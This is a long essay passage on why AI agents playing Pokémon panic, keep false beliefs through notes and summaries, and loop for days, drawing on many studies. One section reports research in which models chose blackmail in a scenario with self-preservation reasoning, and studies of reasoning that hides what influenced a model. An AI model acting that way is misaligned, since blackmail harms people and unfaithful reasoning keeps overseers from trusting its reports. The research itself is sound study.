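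The training seems to have changed more than Gemma's choice of words. The team measured signs of emotion in the middle of the network and found them weaker in the retrained model, even when it processed frustrated text. Adjusting only a few middle layers worked almost as well as adjusting all the layers, while adjusting only the layers closest to the output did little.

But the retrained model still had trouble recovering once a response had become distressed. When the researchers started it partway through an extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher. None of the models they tried recovered consistently. Text already in the context can evidently keep distress going even in a model that rarely starts it, and a self-sustaining panic on the stream would require this effect.

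The study doesn't show that distress makes reasoning worse. Many of the puzzles had no solution, so there was no right answer for a distressed model to miss. The tests of mathematics and reasoning weren't designed to upset Gemma, so they can't show whether staying calm helps it reason under stress. Rejection by a user is also quite different from the difficulties a model meets in Pokémon, such as a cave full of Zubats.

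### What the written thoughts can prove

Almost everything outsiders know about Gemini's panic comes from the text it wrote before acting. Several experiments have tested whether such text shows what influenced a model. Usually, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions that influence.

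In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young also cites an earlier Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model on Hershey's stream.

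These percentages depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Young reports that scoring the same responses in three ways changed the overall rate by as much as 12.9 percentage points. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions without planted hints, for instance when a model defends the same answer to two questions that contradict each other.

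Hint experiments show models leaving out something that influenced them. Gemini's panic raises the opposite problem. Gemini constantly mentioned its low health, but it is unclear whether those thoughts influenced its play.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using four other models in a similar blackmail scenario. They cut off the written reasoning just before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the outcomes with and without that sentence's content. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, and sentences that laid out a plan had more. The researchers suspect that the talk of survival was mostly justification after the fact.

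Anthropic found that steering desperation in Claude's activations had a large effect on blackmail. The other team studied a different model and removed sentences instead of changing activations, so the two results need not conflict. An internal state could drive an action even if the sentences that express it have little effect, and the same could be true of Gemini's thoughts about healing.

The written thoughts still carry some information. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could often read a model's final answer from its activations well before its written reasoning revealed it, especially on easy questions. But when a model wrote that it was backtracking or had suddenly understood something, its internal belief had almost always shifted sharply somewhere in the same response. Gemini's sudden alarm may likewise have marked a real change, even if it was a poor guide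 to the cause.

### Replaying one moment in a cave

The explanations lead to different predictions about what Gemini would do from a single saved moment. The test would resemble the comparison of a healthy and a weak party, except that the party is weak in every copy and only the text or the internal state changes. Suppose Gemini is deep in a cave and has already mapped the way out, so the pathfinder would clearly help. Its answers vary from run to run, so a researcher can restart many times from the same game state and context and count how often it calls the pathfinder on the next turn. To track its behavior for longer, it is best to start just after a review by the critic, which leaves 25 turns before the next review.

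Only one thing should change between versions. The table gives the expected effect on pathfinder calls if each explanation were the whole story.

| Change to the saved moment | Worry is only commentary | Urgent text crowds out the tool | A fear-like state drives the play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword urgent sentences calmly, at the same length and still about healing | No change | Little change | More calls |
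| Delete the urgent sentences | No change | More calls | More calls |
| Weaken the internal state and leave the text alone | No change | No change at first | More calls |
| Strengthen the internal state in a calm context | No change | No change at first | Fewer calls |

"At first" matters because steering also changes what Gemini writes next. By the tenth turn, the context would contain this calmer writing, so the crowding explanation would also predict more calls. The next turn is therefore the clearest test for the steering versions, and the longer stretch shows whether the effect reinforces itself.

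It is hard to change the tone of a text without also changing its content. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small Qwen model impossible coding tasks and varied the tone of one follow-up message. The model talked about shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs with the version labeled "pressure" and in none with the calm version. But the "pressure" message also said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. Messages that conveyed urgency or a threat without this permission led to such talk in only 3 and 2 runs out of 20, few enough to be chance. In Gemini's case, changing "I must get out now" to "I should find the best way out" would make the tone calmer but also add a hint about navigation.

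Macar and colleagues found another weakness in handwritten replacements, which had small and unstable effects, partly because models ignored or overwrote text that didn't fit. Sentences that the model had produced on another attempt had larger and more reliable effects. For the Pokémon test, the researcher could have Gemini rewrite its own thoughts many times and keep the calm versions. Those versions may come from attempts where Gemini already had a better plan, so the researcher should discard any that mention a route.

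Testing a scrambled version of the urgent sentences would also help. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design for models stuck in a loop with a broken tool, in which one condition scrambles the emotional message. If the scrambled words reduce the model's use of the pathfinder as much as the original sentences do, the sentences' meaning can't be the reason.

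Google could run every version of the test, including the steering. Outsiders can't steer Gemini because its weights aren't public, but they could steer Gemma in a similar harness if it plays well enough. They should avoid the smallest models. Usman found that steering toward "pressure" made a 2-billion-parameter model choose shortcuts somewhat more often but had the reverse effect on a 0.8-billion-parameter model, though Usman used only four prompts. Either group should also try a random vector of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size makes the model stop using its tools.

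Smaller effects take more replays to detect. If Gemini calls the pathfinder on the next turn 40% of the time in one version and 60% in another, about 100 replays of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference between 40% and 50% would take nearly 400 of each. The researcher would also need several saved moments from different caves, since even with a thousand replays of one position, they could only measure the effect at that position.

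## False beliefs kept alive by summaries and notes

Gemini's panics came in stretches, but its false beliefs about the game could last much longer because it wrote them down and later read them back. Google's team calls this context poisoning. *Gemini 2.5* describes it as misinformation about the state of the game that gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries, and often takes a very long time to undo.

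### How one mistake spreads

Suppose Gemini wrongly decides that it needs a certain item. At first the mistake is only a sentence or two in its reasoning. If Gemini did nothing further with those sentences, the harness would clear them within 100 turns, along with everything else from that stretch.

But Gemini tends to act on its beliefs, so it adds the item to its list of goals, which stays in the context. The entry looks the same whether a character in the game mentioned the item or Gemini made it up. Once the original reasoning is gone from the context, Gemini can't check which, so it accepts the goal and starts planning how to reach it.

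Gemini then spends most of the next hundred turns searching for the item, so even a perfectly accurate summary of those turns will mention it. Gemini starts the next stretch with the item in both its goals and its recent history. It searches some more, and the next summary mentions the item again.

Older summaries stay in the context until the 1,000-turn compression, so after 900 turns of searching, nine of them could mention the item. Gemini may treat these mentions as a lot of evidence, although they all come from one guess. Compression probably makes this worse, because a short summary is more likely to keep a belief than the reasons for it. "I think I remember a guard who wants tea" could become "the guard needs tea", and then "find tea".

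The critic was supposed to catch mistakes like this, but it had the same context as the player and sometimes added new false beliefs.

Google's team says that false beliefs got into Gemini's summaries as well as its list of goals, so Gemini could correct its goals and then put the mistake back after rereading its own history. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* describes only a false belief that gets into the list of goals, which Gemini then becomes fixated on. If the goals were the only place the belief was stored, Gemini could fix the problem by editing one line.

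### The search for the TEA

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him any drink from a vending machine. In FireRed and LeafGreen, later remakes of the first Pokémon games, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini had evidently learned about the remakes in training and mixed them up with the game it was playing. At several points it believed it had to find the TEA, and according to Google's team it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

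Gemini could hardly have learned the truth from the guard, because he is thirsty in both versions and talking to him again would only have seemed to confirm that he wanted tea. Searching wouldn't have disproved the belief either, because the TEA could always have been in a house Gemini hadn't checked.

The belief was also nearly right, since the guard does want something to drink. But Gemini wrote down the name of an item it could not get. If it had written "find the guard a drink" instead, it would have been looking for something it could buy.

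Some mistakes of this kind are much easier to correct. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 retrospective edited by Julian Bradshaw, describes one that every Claude model makes on first reaching Cerulean City. Later Pokémon games give Pokémon Centers red roofs and shops blue ones, but Claude plays a colored version of Red in which all of Cerulean's roofs are blue. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore walked past the Pokémon Center, which has "Poké" written on it, and declared it a shop. When it then came to a building marked "Mart", it was confused for a while before using a saved screenshot to work out that the first building was probably the Center. Claude was as wrong about the roof as Gemini was about the TEA, but it soon found the real shop and could check a screenshot instead of relying only on its own description.

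Another example from Google's team is the belief that a guard blocking an entrance might move if Gemini enters a house and comes out again. The team calls beliefs like this obviously nonsensical to a human. That's a little harsh. A child who was stuck might well try this once, because characters in Pokémon do move when the story advances. In Cerulean, for instance, a policeman stands in front of a burgled house until the player has visited Bill.

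Trying an idea once takes Gemini a few turns and should show whether it works, but the problem is that Gemini keeps trying it. The team reports that a poisoned context can lead the model to ignore common sense and repeat the same false statement. This could happen, for example, if Gemini's summary includes the plan but leaves out the result, so that the idea would look as promising as it did the first time.

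### How long a false line can last

An example with made-up numbers shows how long copying can keep a false belief alive. Suppose a false line appears only in Gemini's latest summary, and each new summary has a 20% chance of dropping it. With a new summary every 100 turns, the line lasts 1/0.2 = 5 summaries on average, or 500 turns. Gemini took about 106,500 actions in the 813 hours of its first run, so 500 turns is roughly four hours of play.

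Now suppose the line appears in three places, such as the summary, the main goals and the contingency plans. Gemini still has a 20% chance of dropping each copy every 100 turns, but it rereads all three and restores any missing copy from one that survives. The line disappears only if Gemini drops all three copies at once, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. This takes 1/0.008 = 125 summaries on average, or 12,500 turns, which is about 95 hours at the same pace.

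| Where the false line appears | Average time until it is gone | Chance it is still there after 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| One place | 500 turns | 11% |
| Three places, no copying between them | About 870 turns | 29% |
| Two places that restore each other | 2,500 turns | 66% |
| Three places that restore each other | 12,500 turns | 92% |

Three copies that can't restore each other last less than twice as long as one, so nearly all of the delay comes from the restoring. Slightly better checking would therefore help a great deal. If Gemini had a 40% chance of dropping each copy, three linked copies would last an average of about 16 summaries instead of 125.

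The example assumes that Gemini drops each copy independently, which is sometimes too pessimistic. If Gemini gave the guard a lemonade and he let it through, it would probably correct all the copies at once. But the example is also too optimistic, because removing every copy from the context would not change Gemini's training. The team writes that Gemini at several points believed it needed the TEA, which may mean that it dropped the belief and later formed it again.

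### Telling Gemini to play as a newcomer

For the second run, Zhang instructed Gemini to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about events, item locations, and where wild Pokémon appear. According to Google's team, this was partly to prevent such false beliefs and partly to test more cleanly whether Gemini could reason its way through the game.

The team thinks the instruction worked at least partly, because Gemini avoided multiple false beliefs from other games in the second run. But they give no count for either run, and the newer version of the model might have mixed up the games less often anyway. A better test would start Gemini in front of the thirsty guard many times, with and without the instruction, and count how often it looks for tea.

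A model may also be unable to follow such an instruction. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), by the developer Qingze Hu, describes a run of FireRed with Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. Hu told the model, in capitals, not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon games. Just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote a plan that included collecting an item called Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game first mentioned it. Much later, it recognized a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he had.

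Hu points out that Fable 5 didn't exactly disobey, because it treated its memories as guesses and checked them against the screen, which Hu had told it to trust if the two disagreed. This is a sensible policy for a player who half remembers the game. But it wouldn't necessarily have stopped Gemini from believing in the TEA, because nothing on the screen shows that an item the player hasn't found doesn't exist.

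If the instruction does work, it also suppresses useful memories. Google's team says it may have hurt Gemini's performance "in a few critical places", but doesn't name them. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* gives a possible example of such a memory. It attributes Gemini's early lead over Claude to Gemini having memorized the way out of Cerulean, past a small tree on the east side that the player has to CUT.

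Hu's experiments give some idea of how much such memories help. By turn 278 of FireRed, Fable 5 had visited two towns and delivered Oak's Parcel. Hu then ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, a later game set in a different region, which Fable 5 seemed to remember only in outline. It never got across the first route in 763 turns, during which the game started over three times. Hu plausibly attributes the gap to memory, but one short session of each game can't rule out that Crystal's first route is just harder for the model to read. Both runs included the ban on memorized knowledge, so the ban didn't remove all the advantage of knowing FireRed.

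### Claude's first public run

Like Gemini's goals and summaries, Claude's notes preserved false beliefs. Hershey abandoned the first public run after most of the notes had become false and Claude had kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City for a way out.

Starting in the south was reasonable, because the next gym leader, Lt. Surge, lives in a city there. But Claude still had to visit Bill, who lives north of Cerulean.

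A search like this can produce many true notes without correcting the false belief behind it. If Claude tries one stretch of the wall and finds no exit, it can accurately note this and move on to the next stretch, still assuming the wall has an exit somewhere. After a few days it has a long, careful record of a search that could not succeed, and the length of the record makes the wall look important.

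Claude's critic was unlikely to catch false notes because it looked for contradictions, and false notes can agree with each other. Once most of the entries are wrong, a true one may even look like the mistake. Correcting the notes by hand would have defeated the purpose of the stream. Starting again gave Claude clean notes, but it lost its two badges.

### When a true line disappears

Notes can also mislead an agent when true information is missing from them. *The Blackout Strategy*, an essay about the Claude stream, describes a version of the harness in which Claude could keep any number of files and open or close them as needed. After getting through Mt. Moon, for example, it could close its files on the cave and open the ones for Cerulean. This saves space, but it only works if Claude knows where it is. Engadget reports that Claude once deleted its notes on Mt. Moon because it wrongly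 believed it had got through the cave.

A viewer who followed Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 recalled a similar loss in a comment on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*. Claude had trouble recognizing the floor switches in Victory Road, which the player has to push boulders onto. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped it with the puzzles that followed until it deleted the note in an overzealous cleanup of its memory.

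*Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, by Hu, provides the best record of what such a loss can do, and Hu published the complete logs. Each turn, Hu's harness gives the model a screenshot and its own notes. To change anything in the notes, the model has to rewrite them in full. In July 2026, Hu had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, play FireRed for 2,000 turns.

Kimi's first major errand was to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop and take it to Professor Oak. It delivered the parcel at 21:02 and recorded the delivery in its notes. Sixteen minutes later, it rewrote the notes, leaving out the delivery and copying back an old objective to collect the parcel. The harness soon cleared the delivery from Kimi's history too, so Kimi had only the notes to rely on. It walked back to its home town to repeat the errand and spent about 470 turns, nearly a quarter of the run, making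 no progress. During that time, a level 5 Pidgey, one of the weakest opponents in the game, knocked out its whole party.

Kimi's objective had been correct half an hour earlier and became false because Kimi completed it. Many lines in an agent's notes are true only until the agent acts on them, so failing to record a success can do as much damage as believing in an item that doesn't exist.

Hu suspected that the harness's instructions were part of the problem. They listed what to record and called for compact notes, updated whenever something important changed. Kimi had followed them by rewriting its notes 160 times, at an average length of about 700 characters, and each rewrite could drop a line. Hu replaced the list with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and a warning that the model would forget anything it left out, and let the model decide everything else.

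In a second run a day later, Kimi rewrote its notes only 69 times, and they averaged about 2,000 characters. It recorded that it had the parcel, moved on to the next goal after delivering it, and began labeling some entries as verified and others as unverified leads. The run cost 38% more than the first, $22.85 instead of $16.60, partly because the notes were longer. Hu cautions that one run of each kind, with different starting Pokémon, can't prove that the new instructions made the difference. But the logs show where the first run went wrong, and the second run got past the same point without trouble.

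The new rule didn't keep false statements out of the notes. In the second run, Kimi mistook the cone-shaped trees beside the road for steps it could climb. It wrote this in its notes, adding that the knowledge was hard-won and that it shouldn't explore the matter again blindly. After that, according to Hu, nothing on the screen could correct the mistake. A warning against forgetting encourages the model to protect its notes, including the false ones.

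Earlier, a small model running on Hu's own computer had written "All movement directions fail" in its notes and trusted this for more than 1,800 turns while the screen showed otherwise. Hu then told later models to treat their notes as past guesses and to retest any claim that they were stuck or that the game had frozen. Kimi had the same instruction when it wrote about the trees, unless Hu had removed it without saying so. Telling a model to doubt its notes in general may do little if the model has written in a particular note that the question is closed.

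### How much depended on the notes

Over the following year, Claude became much better at keeping and using notes, but this also made it more dependent on their accuracy. Viewers of Claude Opus 4.5, which began playing in late 2025, found that a good note let it repeat a route about as competently as a person, but one wrong assumption in a note could stop its progress for days. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* (2026) revisited these observations after 230,000 steps and found that they largely held up.

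The same run included very good and very bad examples of Claude using its notes. In the Safari Zone, Claude found SURF but left behind the Gold Teeth, which the player has to trade for STRENGTH. Much later, it realized it needed STRENGTH for the boulders in Victory Road. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that it quickly followed its stored notes back to the right place.

Claude needed 112,000 steps for the Cinnabar Mansion, compared with about 8,000 for the Safari Zone. The mansion has switches that open some barriers and close others, and Claude couldn't work out how they were connected. It kept making mistakes and recording them in its notes. Even an accurate note like "The east corridor is blocked", which would stay true in an ordinary cave, may become false in the mansion after the next switch. A useful note would have to include the position of the switches, and Claude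 could only write that if it already understood how they worked.

This is probably why better note-taking helped so much more in the Safari Zone. The paths there don't change, so Claude could explore, write down what it found, and rely on its notes later. Opus 4.7 benefited in the same way in Victory Road, where viewers saw it use its notes to solve boulder puzzles again after the game reset them.

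Some viewers compared Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and has to keep written notes. The comparison explains how the same model could seem capable one day and lost the next. Claude had to rely on its notes, and it usually couldn't remember enough to tell a careful observation from a guess.

Unlike Claude, people with this kind of amnesia can often still learn a skill by practicing it, even if they don't remember the practice. Claude's network doesn't change during a run, so walking through the same cave fifty times doesn't make it better at navigating it unless it has written down something useful.

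## Loops that last for hours or days

Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave with only a few floors and a few opponents, on its first full public run. That is about three times as long as an average person is said to need for the entire game. On the next run it wandered in and around the cave for another 69 hours. Viewers watched Claude walk in circles, try to talk to opponents it had already beaten, and inch along solid walls looking for exits. It also kept taking a short dead-end route instead of the longer one that led out.

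People get stuck in Pokémon too, but a stuck child usually gets frustrated, tries something silly, or asks for help, while the agents could repeat the same few failed actions for days. One commenter on the stream remembered failing to leave the first room at age eight or nine, because the player has to stand on a carpet and press down, and nothing on the screen makes this obvious. So many children had this problem that the remake has a more visible carpet.

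GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red* describes a loop in Cerulean City. To leave for the south, the player has to go through a house and down a path on the right. Claude spent dozens of hours trying to do this. When it finally got through the house, it jumped down a ledge back into the city to talk to a character outside the gym. Characters can't climb back up ledges, so it couldn't return the same way. GamesRadar+ points out that Claude had almost certainly talked to that character before. But Claude probably couldn't remember that, or how long it had taken to get out, and talking to someone new is usually worth a few steps in Pokémon.

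Claude Opus 4.5 had much better vision than 3.7 Sonnet and got through Mt. Moon with little trouble. It then spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around Erika's gym, the fourth in the game. The player has to CUT a small tree to get in. Claude associated CUT with getting in, so it tried to cut through the roof. It could walk past the tree even when the tree was in plain view, apparently because it was looking for an open path.

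After 8,000 steps, Claude gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout, which the game allows. It spent about 9,000 steps stuck at a single spot there. When it returned, more than 13,000 steps after leaving, it found the tree almost immediately.

### Repeating old actions

Google's team noticed that when its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. They call this anecdotal and give no counts. They also distinguish between finding a fact in a long text, which Gemini 2.5 Pro does well, and using that text to decide what to do next.

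The pathfinder still found good routes at that length, so length alone can't be the problem. Unlike the pathfinder, the player had a long record of its own moves in front of it. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so a record of walking back and forth may have led the player to keep doing it.

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing how much of its own history a model could see. They used eight tasks, including a maze, online shopping and a simulated household. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, with step-by-step thinking turned off.

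| What the model could see | Maze score | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 39.0 | 54.4 |
| The last six rounds | 74.0 | 64.9 |
| History cut back to one round whenever it reached twelve | 83.0 | 68.9 |
| The same cuts, plus summaries of what was removed | 78.0 | 68.8 |

Forgetting doubled the model's score in the maze. The summaries made almost no difference on average, so the benefit came mainly from removing the old text.

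The researchers also measured the model's attention to its earlier text. The tenth token of a new answer, for instance, gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position in previous answers, as it would if the model were copying. As the history grew, the model paid more attention to its own past answers, while its attention to text from the environment stayed about the same. Attention patterns can't prove that copying caused the failures, but together with the scores they are good evidence that it did.

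The effect was smaller in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose average rose from 64.6 with the full history to 71.1 with regular cuts. In the household task, the model did better with the full history (62.0) than with cuts (54.5), so cutting the history can also remove useful information.

This supports Google's anecdote, but it can't explain a loop that lasts for days. Claude took about 250 actions an hour, or about 19,500 during its 78 hours in Mt. Moon. The harness cleared Claude's history about every 30 actions, roughly 650 times during that visit, so Claude never had a full record of much more than its last seven minutes of moves.

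A loop could continue after Claude's context was cleared only if a summary or note preserved the bad plan, or if Claude made the same choice again each time it started afresh. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models in long conversations stuck to bad earlier reasoning about as strongly as to good. If the same is true of summaries, a bad plan such as "search the east wall" would be as hard to abandon as a good one such as "take the far ladder".

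### Errors that lead to more errors

Long tasks are hard even for an agent whose accuracy stays constant. If it gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. That chance falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula and shows that the models tested did worse than it predicts, because their accuracy fell as the task went on.

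Their task needed no planning. The model received a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it saw one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but in more than half of its attempts it made a mistake within 15 turns.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

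The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models handled long histories better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if all their earlier answers were correct, but even they got worse when the researchers added errors to the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples, since a model that continues a text full of mistakes will tend to add more.

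The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned to think before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasoned before they acted, so a history of repeated mistakes, such as walking into the same wall, may have affected them much less than the results for the other models suggest.

The thinking models had an advantage that a Pokémon agent lacks, though. They didn't refer back to their earlier answers and didn't need to, because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the prompt, so in principle they could add up everything again. Claude couldn't recalculate where it had been in Mt. Moon, since its notes and summaries were its only record. An agent can't easily ignore its past mistakes if they are mixed up with the rest of what it knows about the past.

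The remedies have the same limitation. Showing the models only their most recent turns helped a lot, because a running total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But a Pokémon agent that saw only its recent turns would forget which ladders it had tried before then. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. It helped some Gemma models at first, but rechecking used up their context sooner. The thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

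Sinha and colleagues also looked for this kind of failure in more realistic tasks, using failed attempts that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar happened in 48% of failures in ALFWorld (a simulated household), 33% in WebShop (an online shop), and 20% in GAIA (a set of tasks for a general assistant). These figures show that agents often repeat their mistakes, but not that seeing an old mistake caused the next one, since an agent that misunderstands a task from the start will also repeat its mistakes.

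### Goals that look close

Google's team calls puzzles with a nearby goal and a long detour "topological traps". They give three examples:

- On one floor of the Rocket Hideout, an item and the correct staircase are to the south, but the player can reach them only by going the long way around, over arrow tiles that send the character sliding.
- Route 13 is a maze with one way through, a narrow pass along the top.
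- On the third floor of Victory Road, the player has to push a boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left, and ignore the other boulders, ladders and exits to the south.

Detours are especially hard for an agent that keeps reconsidering where to go. Suppose the staircase is five squares to the south, behind a wall, and the route around the wall starts by going twelve squares north. After six squares the staircase is eleven squares away, and turning back looks sensible. If the agent reconsiders at every square and has a 10% chance of turning back each time, it completes those twelve squares about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). It would complete a detour with 30 such decisions only about 4% of the time.

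The pathfinder avoids this by planning the whole route at once, which may be why it needed only one attempt in the Rocket Hideout. Google's team says this works if the context isn't too long. The contrast suggests Gemini could find a detour but had trouble sticking to one. Claude's preference for the short route in Mt. Moon looks like the same problem, although Claude also often misread the screen.

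In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem without images or notes. The model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another by following links, in at most 30 clicks. At each step it sees the current page's title, the target, up to 50 links, and a list of the pages it has visited. In hard games, the shortest route takes seven or eight clicks.

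In 86% of its hard games, Gemini 3 returned to a page it had already visited, and it won only 10% of those games. It won every hard game in which it didn't repeat a page. For Claude Opus 4.5, the model that circled Erika's gym, the paper reports repeats in 92% of hard games and a success rate of 1% in those. These figures conflict with the paper's main results, in which Claude won 18% of all hard games. Even if Claude had won every hard game without a repeat, its overall success rate would have been only about 9%.

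The researchers count any return to an earlier page as a loop, even a single sensible step back from a dead end. Harder games probably also cause more repeats and more losses. But when the researchers read 36 games in detail, they found many in which a model alternated between neighboring pages until it ran out of clicks, usually after remarking that it had been there before. The models' opening plans were mostly good. They typically headed for a broad topic with many links, as human players do, and had trouble only when that didn't work.

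Of these experiments, this one probably applies best to the streams, because it used recent reasoning models. Each prompt was short and contained an accurate list of where the model had been, so loops don't require a long context or false notes, though both may make them last longer.

### The ladder Claude knew best

Claude's notes could also lead it back to familiar places. One regular viewer noticed that it was strongly drawn to places its notes mentioned often, whereas an explorer should favor unfamiliar ones. On one floor of Mt. Moon, Claude reached a ladder it had rarely found before, then immediately decided to run back to a ladder it had seen hundreds of times to check whether that one led anywhere.

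Such a habit can keep Claude from trying an exit for a long time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Claude's notes mention the near ladder 198 times and the far one twice, and that Claude chooses between them in proportion to the mentions. It then has a 1% chance of choosing the far ladder each time. The chance that it never chooses the far ladder in 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Now suppose Claude also writes down every visit, so that each trip to the near ladder adds a mention. The chance of never choosing the far ladder in 100 choices becomes

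198/200 × 199/201 × 200/202 × … × 297/299.

Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (198 × 199)/(298 × 299), or about 44%. That is only slightly worse, but the difference grows.

| Choices made | Chance of never trying the far ladder, mentions fixed | Chance if every visit adds a mention |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 44% |
| 300 | 5% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.7% |

Claude would need an average of 100 choices to try the far ladder if the number of mentions stayed fixed, and 199 if it grew. An agent that always chose the ladder with fewer mentions would try the far one first.

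If Claude reasoned well about its notes, it would treat 198 visits without an exit as a strong reason to go elsewhere. The example assumes that Claude instead responds to how often a place comes up and ignores what the notes record about it. One viewer's impression is weak evidence for this, but an experiment has found the same behavior in a small model.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had models choose repeatedly among ten options with different average rewards. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, became more certain of an option the more often it appeared in the context, even if its rewards were low. The paper calls this frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly did not have this bias, and became less certain of an option as it was repeated. But it still showed greediness, which means sticking with the best option it had already tried.

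Claude is much more capable than either of these models, so I expect greediness more than pure frequency bias. Claude would neglect the far ladder in either case. A greedy agent compares only the options it has tried, so if the near ladder has ever led to anything, the agent won't choose an untried ladder over it.

### Nothing like boredom

The same viewer saw Claude write in its notes that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a barrier to the east, then try the barrier again whenever it came into view. The note was correct and Claude could read it. But Claude never became impatient, so repeated failures didn't make another attempt less appealing.

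Another viewer was surprised at how little Claude played around. It would think for a long time, move up one square, think again and move back down. A person would quickly get bored and run as far as they could in every direction. Opus 4.5 later spent more than a week in Silph Co., an eleven-floor office building, because it was convinced that the thing it needed wasn't an item on the ground. It walked right next to items without picking them up, while a bored player would have picked one up just to see what it was.

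Boredom requires some memory of having done the same thing before, which Claude mostly lacked. Gemini's map kept visit counts that could substitute for this memory, but such counts don't help much unless the agent tends to act on them, and Gemini still got stuck in mazes.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies why some models lack this tendency. It looks at a more literal kind of loop, in which a model solving a mathematics problem writes the same text over and over. When it always chose the most likely next token, the small model OpenThinker-3 1.5B did this on 13% of easy competition problems and 51% of hard ones. Across all the problems, it looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model it had learned from looped in 4%.

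To isolate the cause, the researchers trained small networks on a maze. A start point leads to a fork with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves one step toward the goal 70% of the time and jumps back to the start 30% of the time. A network that learned this pattern perfectly would step toward the goal whenever it chose the most likely move.

But the network had trouble learning which branch was correct. If it can't tell the branches apart, it has to divide the 70% among all five, which gives each 14%. Jumping back to the start is easy to learn and keeps its full 30%, so it becomes the most likely move. The trained network kept jumping back and reached the goal in only about 5% of mazes, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%.

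This fits Mt. Moon well. At a fork with five unexplored passages, each one looks worse than leaving the cave with DIG, which is familiar and always works, even if one of the five is almost certainly the way out. At one point, Claude did use DIG repeatedly to return to the entrance. The comparison is only an analogy, because Claude wasn't trained on this maze and nobody has measured the probabilities of its moves.

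Making the choices more random reduced the looping, but the network still hadn't learned which branch was right. In a version whose training examples included some exploration, its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. The researchers therefore call randomness a stopgap.

In another version, the network had no hard choice to learn, because the walker in the examples picked a branch at random and returned to the start only after reaching a dead end. The network should have treated all five branches equally, but it developed slight preferences that persisted. The branch it ranked highest was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the fork. When it always took the highest-ranked branch, it found the goal in only 44% of mazes.

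The researchers then changed the examples so that the walker was slightly less likely to enter a branch it had already visited. The resulting network never entered the same branch twice and always found the goal. This aversion to repetition is about as close to boredom as such a simple system can get. The result also suggests that developers could train the impatience these models lack, at least when the model can see a complete record of where it has been.

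This research is still relevant to Claude's loops, even though they were rarely word for word. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that models start repeating ideas before they repeat exact words, and that loops generally begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse. Claude could be in a loop even if it wrote a new paragraph each time about why it should check the east wall again.

Pipis and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in repeating itself grows the longer it does so. Clearing the history should interrupt this, but an agent can start the same loop again, as happened in Mt. Moon.

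### How the loops ended

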